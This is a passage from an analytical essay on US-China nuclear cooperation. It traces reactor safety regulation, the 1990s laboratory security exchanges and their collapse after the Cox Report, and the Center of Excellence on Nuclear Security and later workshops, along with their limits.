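Fukushima supports the first part of this. Because of a Japanese company's accident, Chinese companies went 19 months without new approvals, and Germany decided to abandon nuclear power. Nuclear operators in different countries also rarely compete for the same customers, so they lose little by helping one another. But even with a shared reputation, each would prefer that somebody else paid for the help.

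The evidence that private criticism works is weaker. Ding offered this claim as an early finding from several industries and gave no figures on plants before and after a review. The rise in pilots' reports at Shanghai Airlines suggests that people are more candid when exposure harms them less. But candour only helps if managers then fix the problems they learn about. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi also belonged to the operators' association, and membership did not prevent the disaster.

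To test the hypothesis, a researcher would want to know whether the plants with the worst reviews improved most and whether reviewers were blunt with powerful companies, but the reviews are confidential. Ding acknowledges that the industry associations' limited transparency makes them hard to study. Outsiders also can't tell, for the same reason, whether a Chinese manager who ignores a bad review suffers for it. The review could matter a great deal if the state company above him sees it and decides on his promotion.

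### How well the plants have performed

The usual public measure is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, on which governments rate their own events up to level 7. Three Mile Island was a level 5. In 2013 Nakano reported that China had never had an event above level 2. In July 2024 Ye Qizhen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, claimed that Chinese reactors had gone 30 years without an operational event at level 2 or above, according to Global Times (2024).

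China had 59 commercial reactors at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026). If the number rose steadily from 11 in 2011, they ran for roughly 500 reactor-years in between (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the same calculation as for the airlines' crash-free run, 500 reactor-years without a serious accident means the accident rate is unlikely to be above one in about 170 reactor-years. But 59 reactors with that rate would have a serious accident about every three years, so the record rules out a terrible safety system but isn't enough to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

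China's experience with nuclear power so far is reassuring but too short to disprove the warning of the physicist He Zuoxiu, who told Dialogue Earth that rapid construction made a Chinese nuclear disaster "highly probable" by 2030. He complained that the industry relied too much on theoretical calculations when only experience could be accurate.

Operators privately compare many figures on smaller problems, such as unplanned shutdowns. A company can still advertise a good score, so published scores may make the industry look better than it is.

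### Did expansion outrun the regulators?

Christopher Ford (2019), then US assistant secretary of state, argued in the speech *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* that Beijing had expanded nuclear power faster than its regulators could handle. He said the regulators had ended up helping to manage construction rather than overseeing safety, and that all three big state nuclear companies had deliberately cut corners to save money. In his one specific safety example, a CNNC subsidiary turned down a recommended training programme that would have helped qualify its Hualong One reactor. If he was right, foreign know-how was on offer, but a Chinese company had too little reason to accept it.

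Chinese officials had raised some of the same worries. In 2010 staff at the State Council's research office warned that the regulator was not independent enough, and senior nuclear officials said China was short of trained and experienced people. But Ford's account leaves out that the government then stopped approvals, lowered its targets and tripled the regulator's staff. China also built more slowly than it had planned. At the end of 2025 it had 62.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, only slightly more than the target it had set for 2020.

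The danger Ford described could return. The regulator's expansion raised its staff from about 9 to 27 per reactor running or under construction. By April 2026 China had 60 reactors running and 36 under construction, according to Global Times' *China's installed nuclear power capacity hits 125mln kilowatts, ranking first globally*. With that many reactors, the 2012 staff would come to about 11 per reactor. Another 16 reactors had approval, and the government approved eight more that summer, according to China Daily's *8 new nuclear reactors given full approval* (2026). To keep up with this growth, the regulator would need to have hired many more people since 2012.

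Ford also argued that China used nuclear cooperation to acquire technology, both legally and by theft, and that some of it served the military. He was plainly right that China acquired technology, since Westinghouse had agreed to transfer its own as a condition of the sale. Nakano thought China would have bought advanced reactors elsewhere if Westinghouse had refused, and China did also buy some from France. There was also theft. In 2014 the United States charged Chinese military hackers with stealing AP1000 design specifications from Westinghouse. Pan accepts that the risks were real but objects to reducing decades of legitimate cooperation to a story of theft.

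The military risk depends on what was shared. In *Addressing Risk in Chinese Nuclear Cooperation*, Mark Hibbs (2015) thought China was extremely unlikely to divert plutonium from American-supplied fuel, because it already had its own military plutonium. Know-how is harder to track than fuel. Ford said a Chinese shipbuilder was illicitly using Western nuclear software in its work on naval reactors, though he did not say where the software came from.

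The cooperation between regulators was much less exposed to these risks than the reactor sale. Lee planned to give China documents that were already public, decide case by case on others, and refer it to Westinghouse for anything proprietary. The most sensitive items were the NRC's safety codes, programs that simulate how a reactor behaves in an accident. These programs could also help engineers design a reactor, and the NRC staff wanted other parts of the US government to review China's access before granting it.

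In October 2018 the United States severely restricted nuclear exports to China, which ended commercial projects such as a reactor that Bill Gates's company TerraPower had planned to build there. The two countries' regulators kept talking, and in November 2019 three Americans from the International Regulatory Development Partnership, an NRC programme, spent a week in Beijing at a workshop hosted by China's regulator, where both sides explained how they use estimates of risk to write rules.

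## Nuclear security, 1994–2010: laboratory exchanges and their collapse

While China's reactor regulators were learning from the NRC, American weapons laboratories were working with Chinese scientists on how to prevent the theft of nuclear material. This work was more sensitive because the Chinese partners included designers of China's nuclear weapons. It collapsed in 1999. The fullest account comes from Hecker, who helped start the exchange and directed Los Alamos, one of the three American weapons laboratories, from 1986 to 1997. He saw more of the exchange than most people, but he is also defending his own project.

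### How a site notices missing material

Material protection, control and accounting gives a nuclear site several chances to catch a thief. Suppose an employee takes 200 grams of plutonium from a can recorded as holding 2,000 grams, then puts the can back in the vault. Protection includes sensors that raise an alarm if he opens the vault at night. Control includes a rule against entering alone and a log of everyone who goes in. If he gets past both, the accounting staff can still measure the can's contents and compare the result with their records.

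Staff can check how much plutonium is in a can without opening it. Plutonium gives off neutrons, and a counter placed around the can estimates the amount inside from the neutrons that arrive together. Suppose the can should hold 2 kilograms. If the counter is typically off by 1%, or 20 grams, a shortfall of 200 grams is far too large to be a measurement error. But if it is typically off by 10%, an untouched can would appear to be short by at least 200 grams about one time in six, and the staff might well blame the instrument.

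In a plant that processes material, the contents of each container keep changing, so the staff have to balance the books for the whole plant:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the month with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg should have 105 kg left. If the staff can find only 104 kg, either a kilogram is missing or the measurements are wrong. A thief could take a little each month and stay within the normal measurement error, so accounting cannot replace guards and alarms.

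Choosing and calibrating a counter takes know-how. But even with a better counter, a manager who expects trouble for reporting a loss may adjust the records to match the readings.

### Ten years of teaching before the exchange

In 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US Department of Energy's laboratories began teaching Chinese scientists to measure and account for nuclear material. Their main partner was the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research institute in Beijing. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories. They set up accounting programmes at home, starting with the Qinshan and Daya Bay power plants.

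Yet when Hecker visited the institute in March 1994, he found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent", even though it had been the main Chinese partner in ten years of American teaching. But there had been only five visitors, and they had mostly studied safeguards, the measurements and records that let international inspectors check that a country is not turning civilian material into weapons. A country can account for its material to inspectors and still guard it poorly against theft.

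Hecker was more worried about the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had collapsed just over two years earlier, leaving weapons material at institutes that could barely pay their staff, and he wanted to know whether China had similar problems. He and his colleagues proposed an exchange to the Department of Energy. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, formally asked the department to set one up.

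That October Hecker took four colleagues to the weapons academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. The facilities were primitive, and the academy appeared to regulate and inspect itself. Hecker saw nothing that contradicted his hosts' claim of a good safety record, but invited guests on a short visit would be unlikely to see such evidence.

### What each side wanted

Einhorn's letter at first restricted the exchange to arms control and nonproliferation. The weapons academy also wanted to collaborate on basic physics and had shown interest in making its weapons safer. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists had asked for American help with electronic locks for their weapons. Washington kept the agenda narrow because many officials worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Six American government bodies supervised the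 exchange, and Hecker found the bureaucracy stifling.

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that the Americans sent no money to China and each side paid for its own contribution, unlike in the much larger American programme in Russia. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories. Since the academy paid its own way, it presumably had its own reason to take part, but that reason may have been access to American science rather than better security for nuclear material. Hu Side, who had run the academy in the 1990s, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material and related tasks.

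Workshops began in 1996. At one in Beijing in August 1997, the Americans explained how their weapons scientists help the government decide which nuclear technologies to control and which exports to license. Eighteen scientists from the weapons academy traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The same week, the Chinese government issued new regulations on the subject.

Pan writes that in 1996, after it emerged that the state company CNNC had sold ring magnets to Pakistan without authorisation, Washington demanded stronger export controls before it would let American companies sell China nuclear technology. Like the FAA's threat to restrict flights, this gave China a commercial reason to write rules, and American experts then taught Chinese officials how to apply them. The academy's scientists told Prindle's colleagues that more people in China would have to understand the dangers of lax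 exports before anyone could enforce the regulations effectively.

Chinese institutes also worried about giving away secrets. The institute that had analysed China's nuclear tests declined to join a study of tremors from mining explosions, because the data might have helped the Americans estimate how powerful past Chinese tests had been.

### The June 1998 demonstration

The exchange's main project was a week-long demonstration at the civilian institute in June 1998. All three American weapons laboratories, the weapons academy and the civilian institute took part. They wanted to show Chinese government and nuclear industry officials how separate technologies could work together to protect nuclear material.

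China provided the neutron counters and a vault-type room containing real nuclear material. The Americans supplied the parts that connected everything, including sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. China therefore already had instruments that could measure a can of plutonium. It lacked a system for checking a door alarm, an entry log and a measurement against one another, or at least the Americans thought such a system worth showing.

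Prindle reports that Chinese scientists had worked alongside colleagues from Los Alamos and Sandia to write the technical specifications. This was a good way to pass on tacit knowledge, such as where a sensor will give too many false alarms. The officials who came for the week would have learned much less about how to run such a system, but they could decide whether to buy one.

A successful demonstration does not mean that anyone adopted the system. The partners were discussing a prototype at a working nuclear site. This would have been much better evidence of adoption, because guards and managers would have had to use it every day after the visitors left. In November 1998 they also planned to start a project on tracking shipments of nuclear material.

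In the spring of 1998 the Chinese government separated CAEA, the nuclear regulator, from CNNC, which ran the civilian nuclear industry. It did this partly so that the companies running nuclear facilities would no longer regulate themselves. The CAAC had gone through the same kind of reform eleven years earlier. But the 1998 reform also cut CAEA's staff from 500 to 50, so the newly independent regulator lost most of the people who could have carried out inspections.

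### What the Cox Report alleged

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and later published an unclassified version.

The Cox Report alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced in service. It claimed that the thefts had saved China years of work, that Chinese spies were almost certainly still penetrating the weapons laboratories, and that China would use the information in its next generation of warheads.

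The report also blamed scientific exchanges. It described Chinese scientists showing off what they already knew to draw out more, and pressing American visitors with technical questions after banquets. In one case, an American scientist on an exchange faced pressure to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy instead, and saw at once that his hosts had understood the hint.

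Staff at Lawrence Livermore, the third weapons laboratory, replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) that elaborate controls had governed the programme from the beginning. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hecker's complaints about the bureaucracy support their claim. Still, scientists at a workshop could informally discuss things that were not on the agenda a committee in Washington had approved.

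The workshops also cannot have been the source of the most famous alleged leak, which concerned the W-88 warhead. The evidence for it came from a Chinese document that an informant gave the CIA in 1995, a year before the workshops began. However, American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other since the late 1970s, and someone could have let information slip on an earlier visit.

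### What the Jeremiah panel found

At the Cox committee's suggestion, the Clinton administration ordered a separate damage assessment. A team from the intelligence agencies, other departments and the weapons laboratories wrote it, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it and agreed.

The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) supported part of the Cox Report. Its main finding was that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. But China had also learned from contact with foreign scientists, publications, media leaks, declassified American documents and its own research, and the assessors could not say how much each had contributed. The espionage had not yet led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed missiles.

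After briefing Congress, a senior intelligence official put the uncertainty more bluntly: "We can't determine how much they got" (Los Angeles Times, 1999). American experts did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or picked up the information from scientists who said too much at conferences. The assessment therefore did not show that scientific exchanges were harmless.

The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) called for a new assessment of the drawbacks and benefits of contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It listed safety, command and control, and proliferation among the concerns that such contacts could address, and warned that the contacts' value "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets". Hecker summarises this as advice not to throw out scientific contacts, which is a little stronger than what the panel wrote. The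 Cox committee had also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks and benefits of the exchanges, so the two groups largely agreed on this point.

Few people in Washington noticed the assessment, and by June 1999 the Carnegie Endowment was describing it as lost in a political firestorm. In March the New York Times had reported that China had stolen bomb secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Hecker thinks the charge understated serious security violations, but he writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

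Members of Congress also objected to the administration's conduct, regardless of how much China had learned. The Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets* records that critics accused the administration of responding slowly, playing down unfavourable information about China and the laboratories, and failing to keep Congress fully informed. Under such suspicion, the administration had little to gain from defending visits by Chinese weapons scientists.

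American officials strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut off the Department of Energy's laboratories altogether for the next few years. The NRC kept working with China on reactor safety, and one of its commissioners visited in the spring of 2001.

### Why the weapons laboratories never resumed

Hecker tried to revive the exchange in January 2004, when he met Hu Side in Beijing. Hu wanted to resume it, but said the Department of Energy would first have to send an official letter to General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing and producing China's nuclear weapons. Linton Brooks, the head of the US NNSA, had already sent one, but Qian wanted a new letter that described the past cooperation as legal and mutually beneficial.

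Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree to call the exchanges "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced too many of them that the United States could not have benefited. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

Hu gave Hecker a personal explanation for Qian's refusal to give way. Chinese media had widely reported the American allegations, and much of the public believed them. Scientists whom China regarded as the heroes of its weapons programme found that even friends and relatives thought they had succeeded by stealing. This would explain why the scientists cared so much about the wording of a letter. But Hecker heard it privately from people with a stake in the dispute, so it may not be the whole reason.

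The letter would not have given China any technology, but American officials would have lost some political credibility by writing it. Without it, Chinese officials would have had to work with a government that still seemed to be accusing them of theft. Barack Obama had also supported resuming the exchanges as a presidential candidate, but his administration did not write the letter either. Weapons scientists in both countries wanted to cooperate, but their governments' concern for reputation stopped them.

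Even if Washington had written the letter, the exchange might not have done much for nuclear security. Hu told Hecker that the academy was much more interested in basic science that would help it maintain its weapons without testing them. Hecker hoped that working together on basic science would build enough trust to work on security too, as he believed it had in Russia. But an American official could reasonably have asked why the United States should help China's weapons scientists with their physics before those scientists would discuss guarding plutonium.

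### The civilian restart

Cooperation resumed with civilian organisations, whose officials did not insist on the letter. In January 2004 the US energy secretary signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism. In May 2005 Los Alamos led a second demonstration at the civilian institute in Beijing. Brooks and the head of CAEA attended the opening.

The second demonstration was closer to the daily work of guarding material than the first. Pregenzer (2011) reports in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* that the two sides jointly evaluated the physical protection of two of the institute's facilities and built an outdoor field for testing sensors. They also held workshops on insider threats and on deciding what kind of attack a site must be able to defeat.

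The Americans also worked with the regulator. According to the conference paper *An Overview of the Cooperative Effort*, US NNSA and CAEA cooperated to improve China's own inspections of how civilian facilities protect and account for nuclear material. How much this changed incentives at the sites depended on inspectors' power to penalize careless managers. In *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, written after the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit, Hui Zhang still called for talks on giving Chinese regulators more independence, legal authority and staff. He also wanted American help with realistic tests in which a mock force attacks a site, because a site with good equipment and procedures can still fail to stop an attack.

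The most concrete results came before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Hospitals, factories and research centres use strong radioactive sources, for example to treat cancer or sterilise equipment. These cannot cause a nuclear explosion, but a terrorist could scatter one with ordinary explosives and contaminate part of a city. According to Hecker, American and Chinese teams improved the physical protection of 11 facilities at eight sites near Olympic venues (Pregenzer counts seven sites). The facilities together held about 7 million curies, roughly the radioactivity of seven tonnes of radium. The teams also removed thousands of sources from 13 sites and moved others to safer places.

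These figures measure only what the teams did. But better locks and fewer sources are useful even if nobody tests them, and removing a source still helps after the trainers leave.

### Did the military sites improve too?

On the available evidence, the organisations that received the most help improved the most, as we would expect if China lacked know-how. The civilian institute received the most help, and Hecker, who has visited China about 40 times, writes that the lax practices he saw there in 1994 have changed dramatically. The weapons academy took part in the 1998 demonstration and then lost direct contact with the Americans. Hecker writes that he and his colleagues are not sure to what extent the military complex adopted the civilian improvements.

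A few pages later he is more confident, saying he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. Hui Zhang gives some support for this. Staff from defence facilities joined the cooperation on civilian security, and CAEA, which is responsible for controlling nuclear material in both sectors, can pass lessons from one to the other. But Zhang also thinks the benefits will be limited as long as the Americans do not know what problems the military sites have.

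This is a serious gap, because the military holds all of China's nuclear weapons and its largest stocks of weapons-usable material. The cooperation improved security at the sites Americans could visit, but the most dangerous material was mostly elsewhere.

The comparison is also weak evidence that know-how was the obstacle. Civilian managers expected foreign visitors and had more to gain from a good reputation abroad, so their incentives also differed from those of managers at military sites. Outsiders can't measure security at the military sites, so it may have improved just as much without American help. The collapse of the exchange in 1999 provides little evidence about what happens when help stops, because the Americans could no longer observe the sites where it would have mattered.

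### Lack of expertise or lack of urgency?

Hecker thinks isolation and lack of expertise were the main obstacles to nuclear security in China. He had expected to find the turmoil he had seen in Russia, but did not. The 1998 demonstration fits his view. China supplied a vault, nuclear material and measuring equipment at its own expense, which an organisation with no interest in security would be unlikely to do. But it needed outside help to make them work as a system.

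American laboratories had been teaching Chinese specialists since 1984, but Hui Zhang dates the significant improvement to the years after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Lack of expertise does not explain this timing. The attacks made both governments more afraid of nuclear terrorism and the United States more willing to help, so incentives to improve security and the supply of know-how increased together.

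The attacks did not immediately persuade everyone in China. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they first told him that it was a foreign problem and unlikely to affect China. They changed their minds only after several visits and workshops, partly because of discussions about material that the Soviet Union had left at its test site in Kazakhstan. Like the guards at Seversk who did not know why their procedures mattered, these scientists needed to understand the danger before they had a reason to act. They were mostly weapons specialists, though, and the officials responsible for guarding civilian sites may already have been worried.

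The Olympics gave China a much more immediate reason to act. Hu told Hecker in January 2004 that he was especially interested in working together against possible terrorism at the Games. A televised attack would have humiliated the government, and the opening date gave officials a deadline. The teams also concentrated on sites near the venues, which is consistent with the Games being the main motive, though an attack there might also have harmed the most people.

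Pregenzer reports that China asked for more security upgrades and training courses in the years after the Olympics, which suggests that the Games were not its only motive. *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015), a joint paper by American and Chinese officials and scientists, describes a civilian partnership that was still running seven years after the Games. The two governments had also agreed in 2011 to build the Center of Excellence.

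## The Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, 2011–2026

In April 2010 Barack Obama hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington, where world leaders discussed how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. There, he and China's president, Hu Jintao, announced that their countries would cooperate on a training center, the Center of Excellence. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding when Hu visited Washington in January 2011. According to *US—China nuclear cooperation* (Feder, 2011), they also agreed that month on a separate center at Qinhuangdao to teach customs officials to detect radiation.

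In 2011 Pregenzer expected work on the site to start no earlier than 2012. It started in October 2013, and China finished the buildings in December 2015. China claimed in the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report* that it had finished a year early, but in July 2014 Hui Zhang had already given 2015 as the completion date. The center opened on 18 March 2016, less than two weeks before the fourth and last summit.

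### Who built it and what it teaches

China paid for most of the work. *China's Nuclear Security* (Hui Zhang, 2016) reports that the US Department of Energy supplied equipment for training people to protect, control and account for nuclear material. The US Defense Department was providing equipment for environmental tests, a mock emergency operations center and a training facility for armed response forces. China was responsible for everything else, including running the center. American experts helped with the design, and Pregenzer reports that the planners based the test facilities largely on Sandia's. She called the agreement a substantial investment by both countries but gave no total cost.

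CAEA set up the State Nuclear Security Technology Center to build and run the site. Creating this new body may have mattered as much as the buildings, because it provided CAEA with experts who did not work for a site that CAEA had to inspect. CAEA had previously relied for technical support mainly on the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the civilian institute that hosted the earlier demonstrations. CAEA also regulates that institute, which therefore had little reason to point out its own weaknesses.

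The site is in a science park 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square, according to Thorpe (2026), a fellow at NTI. It has a mock bunker for nuclear material, a mock facility for practising control and accounting, a drill ground for armed response teams and an outdoor field for testing physical protection. It also has analytical and environmental laboratories. The center trains people, does research, and tests and certifies equipment.

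In September 2015, before the Center of Excellence opened, experts from the State Nuclear Security Technology Center gave ten lectures over two days to managers and security staff at the Hongyanhe nuclear power plant. The subjects included the threat of nuclear terrorism, Chinese and international law, physical protection and security culture, meaning the habit of taking security seriously when nobody is checking. That schedule would have left little time for practice, which the mock facilities allow. Thorpe writes that the center now teaches equipment testing, intrusion detection, armed response and the interception of smugglers.

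The number of people the center has taught is harder to establish. In a press release, the U.S. Department of Energy (2016) counted more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges with CAEA, but these took place before the center opened. China's report to the 2016 summit lists more than 400 attendances at workshops held with the International Atomic Energy Agency and more than 1,280 officials trained at the customs center. None of these figures includes the center's own students. Thorpe says they come from across the Asia-Pacific but gives no number of courses, trainees or countries.

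### What training can and cannot show

Even a large number of trainees would not show that Chinese nuclear material had become harder to steal. A site has to detect a thief, delay him and get guards to him in time. Suppose a thief needs three minutes to cross the grounds after climbing the fence, three to break into the building and three to open the vault. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm and the guards take seven minutes to arrive, they catch him with two minutes to spare. If the fence sensor is off and the first alarm comes from the building's door, he needs only six more minutes, and the guards arrive a minute too late.

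The center can teach guards to respond in five minutes instead of seven, which would let them catch him even without the fence sensor. But if the door alarm is off too, responding faster makes no difference.

A Chinese regulatory official told Zhang in 2012 that guards at enrichment facilities had in some cases switched off the detectors at the exits so that they would need replacing less often. The guards presumably knew what the detectors were for, but they seem to have cared more about the certain need to replace them than about a theft they did not expect. Another course on how detectors work would not have changed their priorities.

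### New rules, equipment and surprise inspections

Before the September 2001 terrorist attacks, China designed its nuclear facilities mainly to withstand natural disasters and accidents. In 2008 China's nuclear safety regulator issued guidelines that told civilian sites to plan for a "design basis threat", a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. The description had to cover outsiders, insiders and the two working together. Operators also had to look for weak points in their defences, fix them promptly and test their detection systems. Zhang reports that workshops with Americans and others later improved this approach, so foreign know-how reached the rules sites had to follow.

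Experts at the nuclear safety regulator told Zhang that China also spent hundreds of millions of dollars from a dedicated fund on updating its security systems between 2010 and 2016. Sites installed better perimeter sensors, biometric checks and radiation detectors at the exits from sensitive areas. The spending at these sites suggests that the government wanted more than an impressive building to show visitors.

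Inspections became less predictable. In April 2014 President Xi Jinping made nuclear security part of China's national security system, and that July CAEA inspected the Daya Bay nuclear power plant without warning. CAEA had selected eight plants for such checks. Surprise inspections give managers a reason to keep the detectors on every day, if failing has consequences. CAEA did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether Daya Bay passed or what would have happened if it had failed.

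The law changed more slowly. In 2015 China passed a national security law, which mentions nuclear material, and a counter-terrorism law, which does not specifically address nuclear terrorism. But the binding regulations on nuclear material still dated from 1987, and the rules for applying them from 1990. CAEA had sent a revised version to the State Council, and Zhang expected approval in 2017 at the earliest.

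### What was still weak in 2016

China had no national standard for the threat that nuclear sites must be able to defeat. Each operator wrote its own, taking account of local conditions. An operator that has to pay for its defences has a reason to assume that attackers will be weak. Li Ganjie, then head of China's nuclear safety regulator, acknowledged in 2008 that power plants designed on this basis might not withstand a large, well-organised group with powerful weapons. In 2016, the regulator still had no plans to update its guidelines.

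No Chinese regulation required exercises in which a mock force attacks a working site. The center's operator planned to hold them at training grounds instead. Zhang objected that this would train the guards without showing how well a real site's defences worked. A drill outside Beijing would not reveal a camera's blind spot at a particular plant. In the United States, such exercises often revealed problems that other tests had missed, and regulators then made sites fix those problems. China may have lacked the experience to run the exercises safely at a working plant, and American specialists could have taught that skill. But Chinese sites would have had little use for it unless somebody required the tests.

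Zhang also worried about plants that process nuclear material in bulk. In December 2010 China tested a small reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. It ran for only ten days, and the operators could not account for a very high percentage of the material. Such a gap could hide a theft, though it does not prove one. The problem is worse at larger plants. At a plant that reprocesses 200 tonnes of fuel a year, the size China was preparing to build, a typical measurement uncertainty of 1% would come to about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year. A loss of that size could fall within normal measurement error, even though it is ten times the 2-kilogram threshold for China's highest security category.

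Computer security was another gap, since China had no rules on it specifically for nuclear sites and did not consider it when licensing them. Zhang was still calling for better physical protection, computer security and security culture, and for more protection against insiders, in *China's Nuclear Spent Fuel Management and Nuclear Security Issues* (2017), published 20 months after the center opened. He evidently did not think the center had solved these problems, though his is only one expert's view and 20 months is a short time to change an industry.

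### Did operators have a reason to spend?

Power companies can pay for guards and sensors from their electricity sales. The pilot reprocessing plant depended heavily on government money, and Zhang thought it might not be able to hire enough qualified staff or buy enough sensors. Money for security was therefore scarcest at a site where theft could do the most harm, because a reprocessing plant separates plutonium, which a thief could use in a bomb, while the main worry at a power plant is sabotage.

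Some managers doubted that stronger security was worth the money and time. Many Chinese experts did not think terrorists could realistically steal material in China and build a bomb, and a significant number of senior industry officials pointed to 50 years without an accident. That record is weak evidence of good security, just as a few years without a crash are weak evidence of a safe airline. Thieves may not have tried, or thefts may have gone unnoticed.

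Fear of punishment caused some of the same problems as in aviation. Zhang's contacts told him that staff sometimes played down or concealed faults to keep a good record. Staff at formerly military plants were also used to secrecy and reluctant to tell inspectors about problems. Staff tended to follow their leader's orders, right or wrong, so a guard who noticed that a manager had disabled an alarm might well have said nothing.

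Zhang mostly proposed changing incentives. He wanted clear rewards, strict penalties and a review of a company's security record before it could win certain nuclear contracts. The review would work rather like the FAA's threat to restrict flights, because a company with poor security would lose business before any theft occurred.

Much of this evidence comes from Zhang's conversations with Chinese experts who wanted to remain anonymous. They knew the industry far better than a foreign visitor could, but readers cannot check what they said. Their reports of problems are probably more reliable than their reports of progress, since they had little to gain by inventing problems in their own industry.

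### Summits and national prestige

Zhang's interviewees said that China wanted to keep its international pledges, improve its image as a responsible country and help its relationship with Washington, where nuclear terrorism was a top priority. Zhang gives China's wish to show leadership as a major reason it cooperated with the United States on nuclear security. Chinese leaders do not seem to have acted out of fear of nuclear terrorism, at least at first.

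The summits strengthened these motives by giving leaders a deadline for having something to announce. Besides the center, China agreed in 2010 to convert a small research reactor from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, to low-enriched uranium, which cannot. China reported to the last summit that it finished the conversion in March 2016, the month the center opened. (Zhang dates it to 2015, perhaps because the institute removed the old fuel that September.) Such a conversion is a result, not just an activity, because a thief cannot steal bomb material that is no longer in the reactor. The benefit also lasts even if the government loses interest.

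Prestige is a less reliable motive for work that nobody can show off. A president can hold a public opening for a new building, but he has little to gain from announcing that a mock attack got past the guards at a power plant. This could help explain why China finished the center in time for the summit while the 1987 regulations were still in force. But summit pressure also affected less visible work. In 2014, 35 countries promised to put international security guidelines into their national laws and let foreign experts review their security. China was not among them, but by the 2016 summit it had said it would join and had invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to review its security at both national and site level.

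After 2016 there were no more summits to prepare for. Xi and Obama had agreed in September 2015 to hold an annual dialogue on nuclear security, and officials first met in February 2016. But a yearly meeting of officials is easier to cancel than a summit of about 50 presidents and prime ministers, and a country that brings nothing new to it loses less face.

### Why the military stayed outside

The weapons academy and other military sites still did not formally take part, because the US government would not say that the exchanges of the 1990s had been legal and mutually beneficial. Zhang (2016) wrote in the Huffington Post that the problem appeared to be "purely political".

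The center's facilities could also have served military purposes, as Pregenzer noted in 2011. Pregenzer suggested that the two countries start by exchanging good practice on the safety and security of nuclear weapons. The Sandia facilities the center resembled had also been used to test ways to monitor arms control agreements.

But the weapons academy's choice of partners suggests that the dispute over wording was only part of the obstacle. Hecker reports that the academy began working with Russia's weapons institutes in the early 1990s and was still doing so in 2020. Russia had not accused the academy of theft, yet judging by published Russian sources, the two sides concentrated on the science behind nuclear weapons and paid less attention to security, nuclear terrorism or accounting for nuclear material. Little is publicly known about this cooperation, and security work may have gone unreported.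 But if the published record is representative, an American apology might have brought the academy back without making it much more interested in nuclear security.

### Stanford's workshops, 2014–2020

The weapons academy's analysts met Americans outside official channels. Hecker had moved to Stanford University, and from 2014 he and Larry Brandt ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts. Their main partner was the academy's Center for Strategic Studies. American foundations paid for most of the work, and a Defense Department programme supported the first two years.

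*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops in Beijing between June 2014 and October 2019. The early ones compared American and Chinese studies of nuclear terrorism, and three teams studied how to detect smuggled material at ports, search a wide area for it and trace its origin.

In August 2016 the organisers asked young specialists from both countries to work out, as terrorists would, how groups with different abilities might steal radioactive material and spread it in an imaginary city. In December 2017 participants took the defenders' side in the same city and judged which of several sets of radiation detectors would be most likely to stop the attacks. The last two workshops dealt with North Korea's nuclear programme.

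The choice of subjects suggests which know-how China still lacked. Brandt and Hecker thought China could by then build whatever security technology it found essential, so they concentrated on how to define threats and decide what a security system must do. In 1998 the Americans were showing Chinese colleagues how to connect sensors, alarms and accounting software, but by 2014 they thought it more useful to discuss what the sensors were for. This focus also reduced the risk of giving away sensitive technology.

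The workshops brought in people whom the official programme could not reach, but there is no evidence that they made any site more secure. Brandt and Hecker acknowledge that success is hard to measure. They cite good attendance, repeated Chinese requests to continue, and new bureaucratic arrangements that their Chinese colleagues devised when politics seemed to block the work. These are signs that the Chinese participants valued the meetings. The new arrangements are the strongest sign, because they took effort and may have carried some risk for the officials involved.

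The pandemic halted the programme in early 2020. Politics had already made it harder, because Chinese participants faced severe limits on foreign travel after 2013.

### When official cooperation stopped

NTI blames strategic competition for the end of official cooperation, but neither NTI nor Thorpe says when that cooperation ended. Thorpe writes that talks have become politically damaging for officials, even on subjects unrelated to the underlying dispute.

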